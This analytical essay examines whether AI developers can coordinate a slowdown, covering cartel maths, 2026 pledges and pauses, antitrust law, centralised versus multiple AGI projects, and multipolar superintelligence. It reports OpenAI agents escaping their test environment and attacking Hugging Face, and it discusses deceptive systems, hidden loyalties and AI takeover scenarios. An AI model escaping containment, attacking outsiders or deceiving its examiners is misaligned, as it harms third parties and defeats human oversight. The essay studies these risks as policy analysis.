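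The economist Mancur Olson gave another reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a small group gets a larger share of any common benefit. Suppose a slowdown would be worth 100 units to all developers together, and one of them could bring it about by giving up 30 units. With two equal developers, each would get 50 units from the slowdown, so either would be willing to give up the 30 alone. With five, each would get only 20, so each would wait for another to act.

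Using similar reasoning in *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz expected great powers to do more to manage the world's common problems when they were few in number and far ahead of other states. AI has few leading developers, but they are not far ahead of the others.

Olson's argument also depends on who benefits. Most of the people a slowdown might protect do not own or work for an AI company. If the developers received only 10 of the 100 units of benefit, even a monopolist would refuse to give up 30 to slow down. With few developers, fewer companies have to make the sacrifice, but most of the benefit still goes to people outside them.

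Olson also noticed that companies sharing a market need almost everyone to join an agreement, because a company that stays out can take the others' customers. The last company to join can therefore demand a lot in return for joining.

### How patient the parties must be

The standard theory of price-fixing shows how much the number of companies matters. Suppose n equal companies agree on a high price and split a profit of 60 equally each month. Any company can cheat by charging slightly less and take the whole 60 for one month. The others then abandon the agreement, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero from then on.

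Let δ be the value a company puts on next month's profit as a fraction of this month's. Keeping the agreement is worth (60/n)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 60. The agreement therefore lasts only if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two companies need a δ of at least 0.5, while six need at least 0.83. A company that fears bankruptcy or has impatient investors will have a low δ and may cheat even in a small group.

This result assumes that rivals notice cheating within a month. If they take k months, the cheat collects the full profit for longer, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Delay is a serious problem for AI developers because training, unlike prices, is not public. A company could stop work on one model, announce a pause, and quietly move its researchers to another.

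A single breach might also end the contest. The threat of a price war deters cheating only if the cheat will still have rivals afterwards. Let q be the chance that one breach gives a developer such a large lead that it keeps the whole market for good. With immediate detection, the condition is now:

δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n

If q is as high as 1/n, no company is patient enough to keep the agreement.

| Number of companies | Minimum δ if rivals detect cheating in one month | Minimum δ if detection takes four months | Chance of a permanent win that makes agreement impossible |
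|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 13% |

Having fewer companies still helps under these harsher assumptions, but two companies with slow detection need about as much patience as six with fast detection. The table also leaves out new entrants. If the three leading companies stopped improving their models and everyone else continued at the usual pace, five more developers would catch up within about eight months.

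Other differences make a slowdown easier to keep than a price agreement. A developer that breaks it risks causing a disaster that would harm itself too. Developers could also keep selling their existing models. But the others can punish a cheat only by racing again, and a cheat may doubt that they would take that risk.

### What the companies promised in 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. If every developer adopted this rule, closely matched developers would never pause.

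In June, Anthropic's research institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). This condition could work for closely matched rivals if they can check on one another.

Researchers at the companies added to the pressure in July with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its signatories included Leo Gao of OpenAI, who argued that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The researchers had no power to commit their employers to cooperating.

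On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

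*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*). It would be hard to get fifty leading companies to endorse a slower pace in a day, so this is some evidence that talks are easier to start when there are few developers.

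But the companies had endorsed an idea without agreeing on terms. They had not said how much they would slow down, what would trigger a pause, or what would happen to a company that broke its word. OpenAI matched only one specific promise, to let evaluators in, which would help detect cheating if the companies later agreed on a limit.

Meta did not join them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

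Two weeks later, however, Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits the pace of development, which may be why Meta could sign despite seeing no need for a slowdown. Nvidia is a supplier rather than a rival developer, and no Chinese developer signed.

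### What they did

The clearest pauses came from companies acting alone, usually after something went wrong. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on the next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September after another incident, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

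These pauses did slow OpenAI down, but they don't show that rivals can cooperate. A company whose own system has just attacked outsiders has reasons to pause regardless of what its competitors do, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The interruption was also short. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

Anthropic's latest delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at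 detecting misuse.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace Epoch AI measured, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points on its capabilities index, more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. Anthropic therefore accepted a real risk of falling behind, although its February policy would not have required it to.

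Not all of its rivals followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. There was no agreement for Google to break, and the theory predicts this behaviour when one company slows down and nothing obliges the others to join it.

Outsiders have checked only some of this conduct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

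Most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's proposal, and he announced the delay after the study had ended, so this does not prove that Anthropic broke a promise. But the estimate suggests that the delay is small compared with the speedup. If a company working at double speed lost six weeks completely, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows why verification is hard. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see this evidence but, if Anthropic is right, could use it to go faster.

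The promise about evaluators has produced partial results. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property.

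An evaluator may also hesitate to report a breach by a company it depends on for a lot of money. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. METR does not accept payment for its work, which makes its findings easier for a rival to trust.

OpenAI has suggested a measurement that would need less access. In November it published data on its models' perplexity after pretraining, a measure of how well they predict text, and asked other developers to do the same. Shared figures could reveal a sudden jump in one company's progress. But companies would have to report them honestly, and the figures would not reflect improvements from later stages of training.

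### Competition law

American law may forbid a joint pause, the most effective kind of agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn them without weighing the benefits. A court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

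In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, and so would other developers working on similar models. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

| Version | What developers commit to | Legal risk |
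|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A joint contract to test, notify one another and pause | Considerable, with possible illegality per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells each when to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a joint contract |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that requires the pause | None under antitrust law |

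Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement. The price-fixing model has the same difficulty, because an agreement needs quick detection of cheating and a credible punishment.

Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. But a company could still face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

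On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. Even as allegations, these claims give executives a reason to say less in public about cooperation, which would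 make that cooperation harder for outsiders to check.

Critics have reason to worry about an exemption, because an agreement to delay new models could protect the leaders from competition whether or not it made anyone safer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

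### Possible remedies

The companies could first describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department, which can say in advance how it would probably respond. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. But Felstead warns that official guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

New general guidelines would have a similar weakness. The agencies withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The old guidelines protected some joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes, or if the partners together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. An agreement among the leading AI companies would probably meet neither condition. A small group may find it easier to agree, but its agreement would be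 more suspect under antitrust law.

Congress could also change existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many joint research projects and allows participants to limit damages to actual losses. It does not cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review. A separate proposal, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, would let developers share information about serious risks. This would help them learn from one another's accidents but would not clearly allow them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

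A law requiring developers to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei now wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the 14-day period as a planned trial, while Freedom Bunker reports that it is already in force.

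Opponents disagree about whether such a law would go too far or not far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that it would give officials dangerous power and let established companies write the rules. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

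The number of developers would matter less under an enforceable law. A regulator would need more staff to inspect eight companies than two, but the companies would no longer have to trust one another. But the law would not bind developers abroad. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead.

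## One AGI project or several

A government with the power to slow its AI companies could also merge them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a project would end the contest between American developers but put one organisation in charge of what might become the world's most powerful technology.

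Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the likely effects of having one project with those of having several. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, concluded that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and readers on the forum LessWrong disputed it at length in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*

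### What would count as one project

Forethought uses "centralisation" to mean either merging all western (mostly American) AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. One of its researchers later proposed a narrower test, by which development is centralised if only one project does pretraining. Five companies that each need a licence for every large training run would still count as five projects under this test.

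A critic replied that development is already centralised if one authority decides who can train which models and when. This is true of the pace of development, which the authority would control. But the authority would not own the models, so it could not easily use them to take power. The narrower definition is therefore better for studying concentration of power, and the critic's is better for studying accidents.

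A president might be able to centralise development without formally nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a project with this backing could take so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers might dispute such a broad use of the Act.

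Forethought argues that rising training costs can reduce the number of AGI projects without reducing it to one, though some people think they make a single project inevitable. Suppose AGI would bring in total revenue of 100 and cost each project 40 to train. Two projects could each earn 50 and make a profit. With a third, each would earn about 33, and all three would lose money. Price competition could reduce total revenue until only one project is profitable, but rising costs alone do not guarantee that outcome. Government involvement does not guarantee it either, since governments can work closely with several defence contractors at once.

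### Racing and the speed of progress

A single American project would not have to race domestic competitors. Forethought thinks this benefit would be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Competition can also reward safety. Rivals have reason to look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

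One commenter in the LessWrong discussion saw little sign of this "race to the top", arguing that the safety research companies had published mostly had no direct commercial use and that pressure to publish safety policies had produced weak ones. According to a later comment, many customers had switched to more capable models even though these sometimes lied to them. Companies do respond to some faults that customers notice. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that made one of its models flatter users. But competition on safety is least reliable for the flaws that could lead to loss of control, because customers are unlikely to notice them.

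The effect on racing with China is harder to predict, since pooling resources could lengthen the American lead or provoke China into speeding up. It is also unclear how much pooling would help. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five large American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone in December 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling every year, so it could expect to have roughly that much on its own in a little over a year. The gain from a merger would be even smaller than this suggests, because the companies need many of those chips to serve their customers.

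Several commenters thought centralisation would slow progress overall. One pointed out that a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. The best-run of several competing companies will probably make these decisions better than a single organisation that has never had to compete.

The Manhattan Project, a centralised government programme, built an atomic bomb in about three years. The commenter who expected a slowdown replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before, so the project shows only that a large effort achieves more than almost none. This slightly understates the work of Britain, which had begun its own programme by 1941, but the main point is sound. AI companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so a government project would not start from nothing.

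The same commenter gave nuclear fusion as an example of a harmful merger. In the 1960s, researchers were trying many reactor designs and learning quickly. Then a group that favoured the tokamak, which holds hot gas in a ring-shaped magnetic field, won most of the government funding for half a century, and progress became very slow. Another commenter objected that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have led to centralisation rather than the reverse. In reply, someone estimated that about half of recent fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, many of which date from the 1960s. That supports the view that central funding neglected promising alternatives, though few would call any of these designs a success yet. AI developers already use similar methods, so merging them might lose less variety than centralising fusion research did.

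Whether a slowdown would be good depends on its purpose. Forethought considered it a drawback because it would shorten the lead over China. Its critic welcomed the extra time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but one of Forethought's researchers answered that bureaucracy would also delay safety work. A single project could choose its delays better. If its researchers saw signs that a model was deceiving them, they could stop to investigate without a domestic rival overtaking them, and they would have fewer people to persuade. But if the government had founded the project to beat China, political pressure might make it hardest for the project's leaders to pause when a pause was most needed.

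### One bad project or one good one

The most developed argument for centralisation in the discussion starts from the point that every extra project is another chance of catastrophic failure. In this argument, building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. The safest policy is to draw as seldom as possible and use each aligned system to improve the contents of the urn before drawing again.

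The number of AGI projects matters much less if aligned systems can contain misaligned ones. The commenter doubted that they could, because people are easy to kill, extortion works, and engineered diseases are easier to spread than to stop. If the commenter is right, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would give little protection.

A defender of several projects replied that one good project might save all the others. It could find a solution to alignment and share it, show by experiment that standard training produces systems that seek power, or develop safe practices that are also profitable. The critic gave a shared solution a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for the experimental evidence and 20 per cent for the safe practices. The critic also doubted that a company would give its most valuable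 discovery to competitors.

The defender of several projects would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a 40 per cent chance of solving it. Having five is better if the two successful projects can contain the other three or persuade them to change their methods. But if any of the three could cause an irreversible disaster first, having five would almost certainly end in failure, while having one would leave a 40 per cent chance of success.

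This suggests that extra projects may be most useful while AI systems are too weak to cause an irreversible disaster. The defender accepted that extra projects could do more harm than good once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation. A later commenter on the same side thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

### Protecting the model from thieves

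A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to do it. It could also expect the government's best defences. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

With several projects, a thief can choose the least secure. In one commenter's illustration, an attack on a single project has a 50 per cent chance of success. Three projects might each attract less effort, so that each attack has only a 33 per cent chance, but the thief would still have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For three projects to be as safe together as the single one, each would have to keep the chance below about 21 per cent.

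As with accidents, a flaw shared by all three projects would bring their combined risk closer to that of a single project. A large merged project could also be easier to infiltrate than several small ones. Forethought's researchers gave the example of a government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. This would leave fewer organisations to infiltrate but more than triple the number of people a spy could recruit.

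Forethought also argued that security only has to be good enough, not the best possible. One of its researchers expected the American government to be able to protect two to five projects at the fourth level of a common five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth. If so, security is a reason to limit the number of projects but not to insist on one. If the government can properly protect only one, that may be the strongest practical argument for centralisation, and Forethought listed this possibility among the main ways its verdict could be wrong.

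### Who could stop the people in charge

Centralisation would give one organisation all the chips and researchers that several now have. It would also make wrongdoing harder to expose, because few outsiders understand how frontier models work, and after a merger most of the experts who do would have the same employer.

If there were only one AGI project, everyone else would probably have worse AI. A company with competitors must sell its good models fairly soon and at a reasonable price, or customers will go elsewhere. A monopolist could sell an older model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than ten. Officials and the project would then be less independent of each other.

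Together, these changes would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but AI systems could do much of their work. Forethought was especially worried about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some small group. A government might give such a system control of weapons or surveillance without knowing whom it would obey. Competing developers could test one another's systems for these biases, though fierce competition might give executives an excuse to skip the tests.

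A single group could impose its values on everyone without breaking any law. If most people relied on one project's AI for advice, education and news, its managers' views about politics or religion could influence billions of people, and there would be no rival product based on different views. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for considering more decentralised futures, warns that this influence could become permanent. It also argues that such a powerful project would attract ruthless people, who would be willing to do more than others to reach the top. An untrustworthy director could therefore eventually succeed a trustworthy one.

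The essay adds that a single organisation is a single point of failure and would test its systems less thoroughly than many organisations would. A deceptive AI system would then need to fool only one set of examiners. These are good arguments against relying on a single project. The essay's historical argument is weaker. It claims that unipolar government has gone together with totalitarianism, but nobody has ever governed the whole world, so the evidence has to come from individual states. Those states had foreign rivals, and some of their victims could flee.

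A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that these dangers matter only if people remain in control of AI. If the first AGI is likely to escape control, the commenter argued, its owner hardly matters, and humanity should choose the arrangement that makes escape least likely. The commenter also preferred rule by almost any human group to permanent rule by an AI. One of Forethought's researchers was less sure, because some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

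The case for centralisation depends heavily on estimates of the risks. Suppose centralisation would cut the risk of loss of control by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone weighing these two risks would then support centralisation only if they put the risk of loss of control above 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, centralisation would remove two points of risk and add three, while at 30 per cent it would remove six. Forethought's researchers put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which helps to explain their verdict. They acknowledged that they had not modelled the trade-off.

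### Checks inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on centralisation but asks how a government could make it safer. One proposal is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs. Staff and leadership could each call an emergency pause. Workers could raise safety concerns through a formal dissent channel, with a representative who would speak for them and keep them anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints, not just record them.

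Hastings-Woodhouse suggests handling urgent warnings with a system modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to national security threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would help if engineers discovered a dangerous ability in a model and their managers were slow to respond.

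These checks work better against ignorance and delay than against bad intentions. A fast warning system is useless if the person who receives the warning is the one misusing the model. The board is more promising because Congress could protect its members from dismissal, but it would still need accurate information from the project and someone willing to enforce its decisions. A government monopoly would not lose business to competitors as a company does when it ignores its customers, so it would obey its charter only while someone could enforce it. Forethought asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring such limits once it became very powerful, and had seen no convincing answer.

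### Two or three projects that collude

Rival AGI projects protect the public from a seizure of power by one of them only if they are closely enough matched to resist it. Suppose the leaders of each of three projects independently have a 5 per cent chance of attempting a seizure. If an attempt can succeed only with the help of all three projects, the risk is one in 8,000. But if any project could succeed by itself, the risk is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if there were only one project.

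Forethought proposed rules that would keep leading developers closely matched. The leader might have to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute. But selling weights would give thieves more places to steal a powerful model from.

Even well-matched projects could collude. A small number of developers would find it easier to agree on safety, but also on shutting out competitors, hiding accidents or supporting an illegitimate ruler. Three colluding projects might be worse than an official monopoly, because they would have no common board and the public might still believe that they were checking one another.

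But each member of a conspiracy could betray it. Competition authorities take advantage of this by offering leniency to the first company to report a price-fixing cartel. A project that exposed the others could win public trust and many of their customers. These incentives work as long as the government is not part of the conspiracy. If a president pressured all three projects, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the one-in-8,000 figure would be far too low.

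Projects might also withhold their best systems without any agreement to do so. A commenter imagined five equally advanced projects. Each would have to spend $10 million to offer its model for sale, and a sole seller would earn $100 million. If two or more sold, competition would drive prices down to the cost of running the model, and each seller would lose its $10 million. All five might therefore keep their models private and punish any project that started selling. The commenter thought this unlikely, since the first seller has an advantage and companies rarely leave a profitable market empty. Still, the example shows that the public's bargaining power comes from developers' offers to sell rather than from the number of developers.

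### One project that licenses its model to many companies

Some proposals would pool computing power but divide authority over its use. In one version, a single project would only pretrain models, test them for catastrophic dangers and do the further training this work requires. More than five private companies would then adapt and sell the models. The law would ban the central project from selling AI services, so it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use the profits for political lobbying.

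This would preserve much of the choice that competition gives customers. A hospital that disliked one company's terms could go to another, and the companies could build products that reflected different values. Their engineers could also examine the central project's work as outside experts.

Every company would depend on the same supplier, so a hidden loyalty in the original model might survive in all their products. An engineer who found one might hesitate to reveal it if the project could cancel the employer's licence, so an independent court or regulator would need to enforce the licensing rules. The proposal also lets the central project train AI agents for research, and it could use the best of them to improve its own models. That is the activity most likely to produce a decisive strategic advantage, and a ban on selling services would not prevent it.

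Forethought also suggested the reverse arrangement, in which several companies train models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. This body could prevent a rush without having a powerful model of its own. Its members might favour established companies or give in to political pressure, but the companies would still have their own models and experts, so they could resist if the members abused their position.

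Forethought thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement was larger than the difference between one project and several. This is persuasive advice for people designing institutions, who may have more influence over the details than over the initial decision. It is less helpful to a legislator who must vote on a merger before anyone knows which version will result. Some commenters thought the result would depend mainly on who ran the project, and one expected President Trump to appoint somebody who would ignore the dangers. Unlike a system of several projects, a merger could let a single bad appointment decide the outcome.

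### Joint international projects

The case for merging projects is stronger across borders than within one country, because a joint project could end a race between two governments that no regulator can restrain. A Forethought researcher made this point but thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to such a project.

If governments did agree to a shared project, each would have a reason to run a secret one as well, because its scientists could use what they learned from the shared project at home. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that governments would put more effort into the shared project than into their secret ones. Security against members would also be weak, because they would already have access to the project.

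Several governments running a joint project could check one another better than one government could check itself, at least while they disagreed. But they might also struggle for control of the project, or agree to exclude everyone else. They might be able to divide authority by encrypting the model and splitting the key between members, so that none could run it alone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes related methods for training encrypted models but says that they are not yet practical for large AI systems.

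According to one commenter, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a looser arrangement, in which a coalition would coordinate the development of several AGIs rather than build a single model. Its members could, for example, train them at the same time on separate clusters of chips. No member would get far ahead, and each would have its own system if another misused one. However, the members would have to trust each other's reports about what they were training, or inspect the chips. Each additional system would also add another chance of an accident.

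### A world with one top decision-maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. It could prevent wars and arms races because nobody could challenge its decisions, but for the same reason nobody could correct its mistakes. It would be more powerful than the dominant state in unipolar theory, which other states can still resist.

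A single western project would not be a singleton as long as China or anyone else could resist it, and having several developers would not prevent a singleton. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes an example from Bostrom in which a project has a six-month lead and AI takes a year to progress from human level to strong superintelligence. The AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which progress speeds up and the rest takes only three months. The leader finishes after 12 months, while its nearest rival doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15. A six-month lead, which might look modest in an ordinary industry, could then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

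A singleton might also be an AI system that its developer no longer controls. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge calls a future with one controlling AI "monotheism" and a future with several in rough balance "polytheism". These terms refer to the number of AI systems, which can differ from the number of developers. One developer could build several systems with conflicting goals, or five developers could each build a system and one of those systems could disable the rest. Many copies of a single model might also act together and count as one power, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

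### Several superintelligent systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer among several superintelligent systems than under one. They consider systems that plan, seek power and improve themselves, and suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. People might also form coalitions with systems that do not share their values, as small states do with large ones.

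The conclusion depends on how many allies humanity needs. The table assumes 20 systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| Aligned systems needed to protect humanity | Chance of having at least that many among 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Twenty systems are better than one if humanity needs four or fewer allies among them. If it needs five, a single system with a 10 per cent chance of being an ally is better. A large population of systems is very likely to include some allies but very unlikely to include a majority. If all 20 systems had the same flaw, they would offer little more protection than one.

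The comparison with small states may also be too hopeful. A small state can offer a larger one territory, goods or a vote in an international body, but it is unclear what people could offer a superintelligent system that it could not make or take for itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could die in a long war between AI systems even if many of the systems were aligned.

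They also model whether more than one system would survive. The first system needs time A to prepare an attack. The next system starts later by a lag L and needs time D to prepare its defence. If the first attacks as soon as it can, it wins when:

A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second system is 15 days behind, and its defence takes three days. Its defence is ready on day 18, so it survives. If the second system is instead 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, it is destroyed before it starts its defence. Having more developers tends to shorten the lag between one system and the next. It also gives an attacker more opponents to defeat, and a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

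The model leaves out bargaining, which could let the systems avoid a fight if they trusted one another to keep an agreement. It also assumes that somebody has already built a power-seeking AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more developers would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build one, and harder to detect and disable any that appeared. They therefore doubt that adding developers would make people safer overall, even though they prefer a world with several superintelligent systems to a world with one.

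## Two AI superpowers

Waltz expected two hostile superpowers to become careful, and the United States and China are the obvious candidates in AI. Together they have most of the world's AI compute, and no authority stands above them. But circumstances also helped the Cold War superpowers to be careful. Each could destroy the other and count most of the other's missiles, the balance between them changed slowly, and neither left its most dangerous decisions to an ally or a company. The United States and China may lack some of these advantages in AI.

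### Mutual vulnerability

Both countries have nuclear weapons, so each can already do terrible harm to the other. AI would change this only if it could take away one side's ability to strike back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile defence that stops everything the rival fires. They call such an advantage a "strategic monopoly". With a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", a country would have far better drones or cyberweapons, but its rival could still retaliate.

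In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why he doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that a threatened country could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome.

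Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch. The attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. A single flaw in the attacker's plan could leave many more intact.

Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears can be dangerous, because a government that believes its weapons will soon be useless may use them too early in a crisis. Fearon is also reluctant to take superintelligence seriously because nobody can define it constructively. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

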